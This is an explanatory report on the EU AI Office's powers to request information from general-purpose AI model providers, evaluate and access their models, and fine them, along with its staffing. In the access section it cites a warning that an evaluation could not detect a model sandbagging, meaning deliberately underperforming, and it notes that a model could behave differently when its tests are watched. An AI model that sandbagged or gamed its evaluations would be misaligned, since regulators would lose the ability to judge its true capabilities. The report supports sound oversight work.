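# The EU AI Office's power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, and whether it has the capacity to use it

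## What is the AI Office, and what does it supervise?

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises companies developing general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Its powers come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents from these companies, evaluate their models and require changes, and companies that don't comply with any of these can be fined. People disagree about whether the Office has the staff and expertise to do this well. That depends partly on how much it has to supervise, which has grown since the Act came into force.

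Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and regulates them according to how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and several high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring credit. A separate chapter covers models, the trained programs inside those products, and its duties apply to the model itself, however it is eventually used.

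### Models, providers and systemic risk

In law, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into a variety of products. Those words leave plenty of room for argument, so in practice the Commission counts arithmetic. Under the guidelines summarised in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations. (These are single calculations on numbers with a decimal point, the usual measure of how much computing went into a model.)

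The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market, whether for money or for free. Providers can be based anywhere, including outside the EU, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains. A company that offers Europeans a chatbot running on its own model has normally placed that model on the market too. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model (trains it a little further) does not automatically become a provider, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines.

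Models that carry "systemic risk" bring extra duties. The legal definition ties this risk to "high-impact capabilities" and to harm that can spread at scale (*Article 51*, in the annotated copy of the Act that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, keeps online). The Commission's examples are a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and an autonomous model that people fail to control.

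A model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a hundred times the lower figure, is presumed to belong in this category. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts who advise the Office. The criteria include the model's capabilities, its number of users and the tools it can access.

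The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023 and is becoming outdated. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also favoured revising it and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission could change it by itself through a delegated act, and its website lists the threshold as under review. The threshold matters to the Office partly because it affects workload. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more models that are nowhere near the frontier,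 and the Office has to supervise the provider of every one.

### What providers must do

Every provider has four duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must keep technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under an open-source licence and make its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) public, unless it is a model with systemic risk.

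The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists the additional duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. Some of this work begins before release, because providers must also assess risks from development. The Act therefore leaves most of the testing to the companies, and the Office can evaluate a model itself to check what they report.

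Neither article goes into much detail, so the Code of Practice provides more. Independent experts drafted it with input from around a thousand stakeholders. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. The safety chapter is fairly detailed. Its Commitment 8, for instance, requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. That commitment still left room for interpretation, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting it.

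Signing the Code is voluntary. It gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act, though it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission may take it into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance by some other means. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company not to sign. Christoph adds that non-signatories can expect more requests for information under the Commission's guidelines.

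### An office inside the Commission

The European Commission created the Office before the AI Act was law. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023, and the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) followed within seven weeks. The Office's degree of autonomy was unclear until late in the process. Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*, which drew on a draft obtained by the news outlet Euractiv, described uncertainty over whether the Office would have its own political objectives or only extend the unit already responsible for the Act.

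The AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology. It follows that department's annual management plan and the Commission's internal procedures. Its units and appointments took effect on 16 June 2024, according to the encyclopedia entry *European Artificial Intelligence Office*. The AI safety unit, which deals with models with systemic risk, matters most for frontier models.

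The Office is therefore not an independent agency, and its acts are legally the Commission's. Its officials investigate and prepare decisions for the Commission to take. Under the founding decision, these officials were to come from the department's existing staff, and the Office's running costs were to come from money already in the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The same decision requires the Office to promote the industry it polices by supporting the accelerated development and use of trustworthy AI, with an eye to the EU's competitiveness. A separate regulator could leave that work to someone else, but the Office's officials decide how hard to press a provider while answering to a department that also wants AI companies to do well in Europe.

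Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. DLA Piper's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) points out that providers of models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. From August 2025 to August 2026, the Office could talk to companies but not compel them. It held "technical compliance dialogues", which remain its first choice of tool according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

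### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, expanded the Office's remit six days before the enforcement powers began. The Commission had proposed the law on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The Omnibus was mainly about simplification and delay. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were late. The Commission proposed to postpone the rules for a period that depended on when the standards were ready. In the same proposal, published by the Council of the EU, it also proposed to centralise oversight of "a large number of AI systems" with the AI Office.

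Parliament and the Council, where the member states sit, accepted both ideas but reworked them. They replaced the conditional delay with fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. They also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban, which the Commission had not proposed (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), has applied since 2 December 2026. A dispute over the treatment of regulated products delayed the deal beyond late April, when it was expected, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act* press release, 2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July 2026.

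The delay applies only to high-risk systems, and none of the changes affect the Office's powers over models. Articles 91 to 93, which let the Office request information, evaluate a model and require measures, still apply from 2 August 2026. The enacted text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also leaves the fines for model providers unchanged.

### Which systems the Office now supervises

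Article 75 of the AI Act now makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of AI systems.

One group consists of systems that run on a general-purpose AI model where the same provider, or companies within the same undertaking, developed both the system and the model. An AI company's own chatbot is the obvious case. National authorities keep some systems that would otherwise belong here:

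- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices;
- high-risk systems in critical infrastructure;
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide, so far as Article 74(6) of the Act covers them;
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

The other group is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Systems belong to this group regardless of who developed the underlying model, and the exceptions in the list do not apply to them.

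The Office has exclusive competence over the providers of these systems. This extends to deployers, the businesses and bodies that use a system, only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider. So if a law firm uses an AI company's chatbot, the Office supervises the AI company and a national authority supervises the law firm. If a start-up builds a product on someone else's model, a national authority normally supervises the product and the Office supervises only the model. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, supervises the systems those institutions use.

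The Office can currently enforce only some of the AI Act's rules against these systems. Since August, these have included the bans and the new transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The high-risk duties apply from December 2027, when the Office will also become responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. Accredited testing bodies will carry out these checks at the provider's expense.

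### The argument over centralising

The founding decision had already tasked the Office with monitoring AI systems whose provider also made the model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the Office the sole authority over these systems. The main reason given in the recitals is coherence, since the Commission alone supervises the models and already supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. This seems right, at least for chatbots. A chatbot is hard to examine apart from the model inside it, and without the change, the Commission and a national regulator could both question one company about the same safeguards. Christoph makes a related point about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly.

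Member states were willing to hand over supervision of the systems, but they wanted the Office's powers clearly defined. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes the detailed procedures they added. A company may ignore a "simple request" for information but risks a fine if it answers with distorted data. Inspectors get rights of entry comparable to those in competition cases. MLex's *EU countries refine centralized governance in AI Act changes* likewise reported that governments were consolidating the Office's powers and adding due-process guarantees. Much of this survives in the final law. The exceptions in Article 75 address another concern, that the Office would displace specialised supervisors who know their sector better. The Office must also notify the national authority before it restricts a system on that country's market.

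The Office's planned "sandbox" is a controlled environment where companies can test AI systems under supervision before release. One draft of the law, summarised in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, would have given both national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Board, their joint EU body, a part in running it. The enacted law still involves the authorities but does not name the Board.

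For large platforms, the same draft would have given the authority in the provider's home country a role if the Commission had not opened proceedings over an infringement. The enacted law has no such fallback. A national authority that suspects an infringement can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. If the Office declines, no other authority can take over the case against the provider.

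This is the most serious objection to centralising, and how strong it is depends on the Office's capacity. Christoph warned in May that the extra systems would worsen an existing shortage of resources. Lawmakers responded by adding a clause to Article 64 that entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

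## How can the Office make a provider open its model to evaluation?

A provider that answers the Office's questions in informal dialogue may never receive a formal demand. If dialogue isn't enough, the AI Act lets the Office request information, then demand access to the model, and then impose measures and fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the powers themselves.

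### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, plus any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

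The Office may first invite the provider to a structured dialogue, and may do so again before requesting access and before requesting measures. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted the dialogue to be compulsory before any request for access, because it might show that intrusive access was unnecessary. The Commission kept it optional. Even an invitation to dialogue restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine.

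The Scientific Panel can also ask the Office to request information from a provider when the panel needs it for its own work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a third of the panel's members to agree, and then gives the Office two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the panel members working on the task see what the provider sends.

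### The two grounds for an evaluation

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Office evaluate a model to check compliance or to investigate systemic risk, and the conditions for each are quite different.

The Office may evaluate any general-purpose AI model to check compliance, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. In practice it has to ask for documents first, and a provider that has answered fully can argue that an evaluation is unjustified.

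The Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk at EU level without showing that documents were insufficient, but only if the model is classed as having systemic risk. The Act mentions evaluations "in particular following a qualified alert", so an alert is a typical trigger but not a requirement. Christoph describes evaluations as following either insufficient information or an alert, but the Act's wording also allows the Office to act on its own suspicions or on a serious incident that a provider has reported.

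CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, asked the Commission in its *Consultation Response* (2026) to make clear that access to a model is a last resort. That is a fair description of compliance checks, but the Act has no such rule for systemic risk. Adding one would have made the Office exhaust the paperwork before it could get access to the model, even when it was looking into a possible danger.

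On either ground, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. Article 92 does not require the Board's consent.

### How the Scientific Panel issues an alert

According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and include a point of contact at the provider.

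Panel members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but issuing it takes a simple majority of the whole panel. That means 31 votes, since the Commission appointed 60 experts in June (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). Once the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. The Office can delay the start of this period by asking for more information.

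The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Recitals explain a law but aren't binding, and under Article 90 the Commission "may" act on an alert. So the panel can make the Office look at a problem quickly, but cannot force it to evaluate the model. If the Office acts, it must inform the Board first, and a rapporteur and two contributors advise the Commission on the measures.

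### What the Commission can demand access to

A brief provision in the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model through an API (the interface other software uses to send a model prompts and get answers back) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

Under the implementing regulation, access may cover the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and evaluators may inspect and modify the state of the system while they interact with the model. Access may also include every level that the provider gives its own employees, and may go further. The Commission must set out the means, conditions and deadline in a formal decision, which can include minimum standards for speed and capacity. The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Without these rules, a provider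 could technically grant access over a connection too slow for serious testing.

The case for deep access is that some risks don't show up in a model's answers. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Risto Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, cites an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent testing organisation. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. Uuk also wanted the regulation to say that evaluators can test a version of the model without its safeguards. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still be capable of fulfilling them, and someone may find a way round the refusals.

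BSA argued that access to weights goes beyond what a regulator needs. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model for other purposes, and state-backed hackers want them. An EU demand would also set a precedent for governments with weaker security or worse intentions. BSA suggested controlled API access, joint testing or a secure environment in the developer's custody instead.

The legitimate security worry is mainly that copies of the weights could leave the provider's control, but the regulation doesn't require that. The Commission sets the conditions of access in each decision, and evaluators could work with the weights on the provider's own machines. The regulation also requires the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which a provider can cite if the Commission asks for too much.

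BSA asked the Commission to limit the demand to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, and this point is harder to answer. Many models run on cloud services that the provider doesn't own, and an open model may run on thousands of other people's machines. The adopted text has no such limit, so a provider may have to explain why it can't give access to someone else's servers.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this because a provider that watches the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe replied that logs are a basic security measure and that the Act itself requires providers to protect models with systemic risk from cyberattack. Both concerns are valid, because logging lets the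 provider see the test questions, but without it the provider can't check what evaluators did with the model or whether an intruder got in through their connection. BSA's proposal of a logging protocol agreed by both sides seems a sensible compromise, and the words "to the extent necessary" allow for one.

### Who carries out the evaluation

The Office can do the work itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. There are three ways to choose them:

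- The Commission can publish a call for expressions of interest. It may use the call to create a standing list and then pick experts from the list without another selection procedure.
- It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.
- It can use a procedure under the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs how EU institutions buy services.

To assess an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with an AI provider. It also considers the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout and keep what they learn confidential. Before appointing experts, the Commission must assess whether they have proper information security.

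Uuk's proposal on independence was more specific and, at first, more lenient. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from an AI company, because there are so few qualified evaluators. After that, a conflict of interest with any model provider in the previous 12 months would disqualify them. Experts would also have to wait 12 months after an evaluation before working for a provider, so that they wouldn't write a favourable report in the hope of being hired. The Commission adopted none of these rules, which gives it more discretion. This helps it find experts but makes it easier for a provider to dispute its choice of experts.

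CCIA Europe objected to appointing panel members as evaluators because the panel also issues alerts about models. The Commission must reassign an expert's current panel task if an evaluation could compromise it, but neither implementing regulation expressly bars a member who voted for an alert from evaluating the same model.

### Measures and commitments

After an evaluation, or sometimes without one, the Commission can require changes under the European Commission's *Article 93*. The law calls these demands "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them. There are three kinds of measure:

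- The provider must comply with the duties that apply to every provider, such as those on documentation and copyright.
- It must reduce a systemic risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk.
- It must restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Evaluations matter partly because the Commission needs one before it can order a provider to mitigate a risk. It can fine a provider for breaking its systemic-risk duties on the basis of documents alone. Oddly, Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the Commission can order a model's withdrawal, although that is a harsher measure than mitigation. Any measure under Article 93 must be "necessary and appropriate".

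A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments. If, during a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. If the provider breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen the case.

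In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. This requires a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. The measures can include keeping the model off the market.

CCIA Europe argued that this power to order interim measures is unlawful because an implementing regulation cannot add to the powers in the law it implements, and the AI Act provides for interim measures only against AI systems. The argument has some merit, since the articles the regulation is based on authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and neither mentions interim measures. But Article 93 already lets the Commission demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, so the power may add less than it appears to. A provider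 that receives such an order will probably ask the EU courts to decide whether it is lawful.

### Fines and the right to reply

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules of the Act, fails to answer a request for information properly, ignores a measure, or fails to give access for an evaluation. The maximum fine for any of these is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made.

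Before it imposes a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance can see the rest of the file unredacted, and the Commission can withhold some documents even from them. BSA wanted a right to an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, both of which exist in competition cases, but the Commission kept the procedure in writing.

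The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it ends. Requests for information or access and other investigative steps restart the period, but it normally can't exceed ten years. Time spent in the EU courts doesn't count. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine. None of these periods requires the Office to finish an evaluation by a particular date.

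### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published its draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quoted the draft at length, so the two versions can be compared.

| Point | Draft, March 2026 | Adopted text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Up to all levels granted to employees | The same levels, "but not limited to" them; must suit the evaluation's objectives |
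| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to disable it |
| Experts' past contracts | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
| Time to answer findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Length of answer | 50 pages | 50 pages |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Those words are gone, but the list of grounds is still open-ended |

The industry gained most on procedure. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission set a period halfway between that and the one in its draft. Providers can now object to an expert if they give reasons, which CCIA Europe had also wanted. The Commission may then dismiss the expert, but only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. Experts must also follow the Act's rules on handling sensitive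 data, after CCIA Europe complained that the draft left them out. CCIA Europe failed to get interim measures removed, and the Commission rejected its demand that logging stay switched on.

The Future of Life Institute got most of what it wanted on access, largely because the Commission kept what was already in the draft. The mandatory declaration of interests is a clearer success. Uuk had pointed out that the draft didn't require one, and the adopted version does, covering experts' close relatives as well. Several of the institute's other requests failed. Interim measures remain available only before proceedings open. The Commission doesn't have to publish even a summary of its findings, so outsiders may never learn that an evaluation took place. Companies that complain about the provider whose model they build on have no explicit guarantee of anonymity. Uuk feared that they would keep quiet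 because the provider could cut off their access or raise their prices.

Overall, the Commission gave ground on how it must treat providers and very little on what it can demand from them.

### If a provider refuses access

Suppose the Office suspects that a model with systemic risk could help people make chemical weapons. The provider has sent its test results but refuses to let evaluators use a version without safeguards. The case might then go as follows:

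1. The Office consults the AI Board. Because it is investigating systemic risk, it doesn't have to show that the test results were insufficient.
2. It may invite the provider to a structured dialogue about its testing and safeguards. Suppose this doesn't change the provider's mind.
3. The Commission adopts a decision requesting access. The decision states its reasons, the kind of access, the deadline and the possible fine.
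4. The deadline passes. The Commission opens proceedings and sends preliminary findings that the provider intentionally failed to give access.
5. The provider has at least 21 days to reply. It might argue, for instance, that the Commission asked for more than the evaluation needed.
6. The Commission decides on a fine. The provider can challenge it in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

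The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the maximum stays at €15 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, it is 7.5%.

Article 101 lists refusal of access among the infringements that carry the full maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million, and it has no lower tier. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also gives only that ceiling for model providers. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing access or information, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which would halve the smaller provider's maximum to €7.5 million and cut the larger one's to €100 million. These lower figures seem to come from Article 99. *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists them under that article as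 the penalty for giving misleading information to national authorities or the bodies that certify AI systems.

A fine would not itself give the Office access to the model, and a rich enough provider might prefer to pay. Daily or weekly penalties until the provider gave access would put more pressure on it. The implementing regulation mentions "periodic penalty payments", but neither it nor the Act sets out when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be, a gap Uuk had pointed out in the draft. The Commission also can't order the provider to mitigate the suspected risk without an evaluation, and the Office might learn too little from the public version of the model to complete one. The Commission's strongest remaining option would be to restrict or withdraw the model, and it would have to justify doing so without the evidence it had been trying to get.

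## Does the Office have the people, money and expertise to evaluate frontier models?

The AI Office has more than 140 staff. About 70 of them work in the two units that enforce the AI Act, including roughly 40 in the AI safety unit. Critics and the Commission largely agree on these numbers but disagree about whether this is enough staff.

### Staff numbers since 2024

Reported figures vary a lot, mostly because they cover different parts of the Office. Some cover the whole Office, including its units for robotics and for AI in health. Others cover only the regulation and compliance unit and the AI safety unit (A.2 and A.3 in the Commission's numbering), or the safety unit alone.

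| Date | Whole Office | Staff working on the AI Act | AI safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 (planned) | more than 140 | – | – |
| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 | – |
| September 2025 | more than 125 | – | – |
| 2026, before August | more than 140 | – | more than 40 |
| Late July 2026 | – | 71 | 36 |
| September 2026 | – | – | about 40 |

The Commission announced in May 2024 that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Six months later it had only around 85, of whom around 30 worked on implementing the Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the law.

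By September 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports the next official figure, which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave in a written answer to Parliament. She put the total at more than 140. So the Office took well over a year to reach the size planned for its first day, and it probably missed its 2025 hiring target too.

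Virkkunen also gave the figure of more than 40 for the safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put it at 36 just before the powers began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times put it at about 40 in September. The gap of four or five people matters little, and could come from departures or from whether a count includes experts on loan from national governments (the European Commission advertised for 20 of these in July 2024). The figure of 71 for both units together comes from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

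The European Commission expects to fill approximately 40 contract posts in the AI Office during 2027, according to its call for applicants, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). It reserves the right to postpone or drop them, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. On 31 July 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the EU was expanding the Office with "an additional 38 people". These are most likely the same posts, so they should not be counted as staff yet, although the report's wording suggests that the new people were about to start.

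Nair (2026), in *The Enforcement Desk*, says the Office has about 165 staff. That figure includes the same planned posts, which Nair seems to have added to the 125 staff still listed on the European Commission's *European AI Office* page in May 2026. Adding them to Virkkunen's more recent total would give about 180.

Hiring 40 more people may not help much with model evaluations. According to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, the Office wanted 53 extra staff to centralise enforcement and run the sandbox, work added by the Omnibus. If that estimate was right, this work could take up all 40 new posts.

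### Money and recruitment

The Office's budget is €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations that Transformer quoted in 2025. This amount has no stated time period, so the Office's annual budget is unclear.

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. The Office's 2025 job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with very little tax, while technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI. The Commission's pay scales are rigid, so it can't simply offer a strong candidate more.

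The contracts are not very attractive either. The posts planned for 2027 start with a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a parallel advertisement for a lawyer, mentions a nine-month probationary period for contract staff at this level. Someone who gave up a permanent job to move to Brussels would therefore spend most of the first contract on probation. Even those who stay have to leave after six years, taking their knowledge of the models with them.

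Applicants must be EU citizens and speak two EU languages. The citizenship rule excludes British and American evaluators altogether. The reported pressure to balance nationalities seems to be a softer constraint, because the Commission encourages applications from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but reserves no posts for them. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is "very small". Many of the people in it move to the United States or prefer cities such as Paris and London to Brussels.

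Recruitment is also slow. The Commission first advertised for technology specialists in March 2024 and was still recruiting from that call in December, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Uuk told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. For the 2027 posts, candidates had to express interest by 8 September 2026 and register separately in an EU database. They must then pass a computer-based test before the Commission can hire them.

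The post of Lead Scientific Adviser stayed empty the longest. Applications closed in December 2024, but the European Commission didn't announce an appointment until August 2026, about 20 months later. In the meantime, the Office negotiated the Code of Practice and prepared to enforce the Act. The safety unit also had no head in September 2025. The new adviser, Alessandro Abate, is a computer science professor at Oxford. He will advise on model testing and evaluation, though the job also covers innovation and the adoption of AI.

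Despite all this, the Office has hired some good people. Its early recruits to the safety unit included Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Virkkunen. The share in the whole Office is probably much lower. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in its two 2024 rounds, which would be about a fifth of the 125 staff it had a year later. (This is a rough estimate, since other staff may have technical training too.)

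In its new call, the Commission seeks people who can carry out model evaluations and specialists in loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also seeks lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The call doesn't break down the 40 posts by role.

### How many people would be enough?

Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two AI Act units by the end of 2025. He pointed out that Virkkunen had promised a team of that size to enforce the Digital Services Act by the same date, and that the UK already had more than 150 people working on advanced AI, even though it had no law to implement. The two units had 71 staff when enforcement began, about a third of what he wanted. If the Commission fills all the posts planned for 2027, the units will have about 111.

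The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice shared his concern. *Regulating AI Agents*, a March 2026 paper, notes that they doubted the EU could enforce its rules effectively with so few resources. They had spent months working out what providers should do, so they had a good idea of how much there would be to check. The paper adds that the shortage is worst for AI agents, and that Brussels and the national authorities are competing for the same few specialists. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 20 people, also found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement.

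Virkkunen gave the Commission's most direct reply to this question in a written answer to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. He had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after the revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. Besides the staff figures, she cited support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and noted that providers would have to give information and access from August. Her answer is good on the Office's powers but weaker on its capacity. With compulsory access, the Office no longer has to negotiate for every document, but it still needs people to read the documents and test the models.

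The think tank Pour Demain has proposed the most specific staffing target. Christoph reports that it found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

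Christoph doesn't show the calculation behind the target of 160 staff, but other figures allow a rough check of how ambitious it is. If everyone in the two AI Act units counts towards the target, the Office would need 49 more people after 2027, or about 16 a year. That seems achievable, since the whole Office grew by about 40 in the nine months to September 2025. But one of those units, regulation and compliance, also deals with banned practices and high-risk systems. If only the safety unit counts, it would have to quadruple its staff in about four years, which would be very difficult under the current pay and hiring rules.

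The staffing target doesn't look excessive next to the UK's institute, which had about 250 staff in 2025. But nobody can know the right number for 2030 with much confidence, because it depends on how many models cross the systemic-risk threshold and how much testing the Office outsources. The closest the Commission has come to a response is the recruitment call, which covers only 2027.

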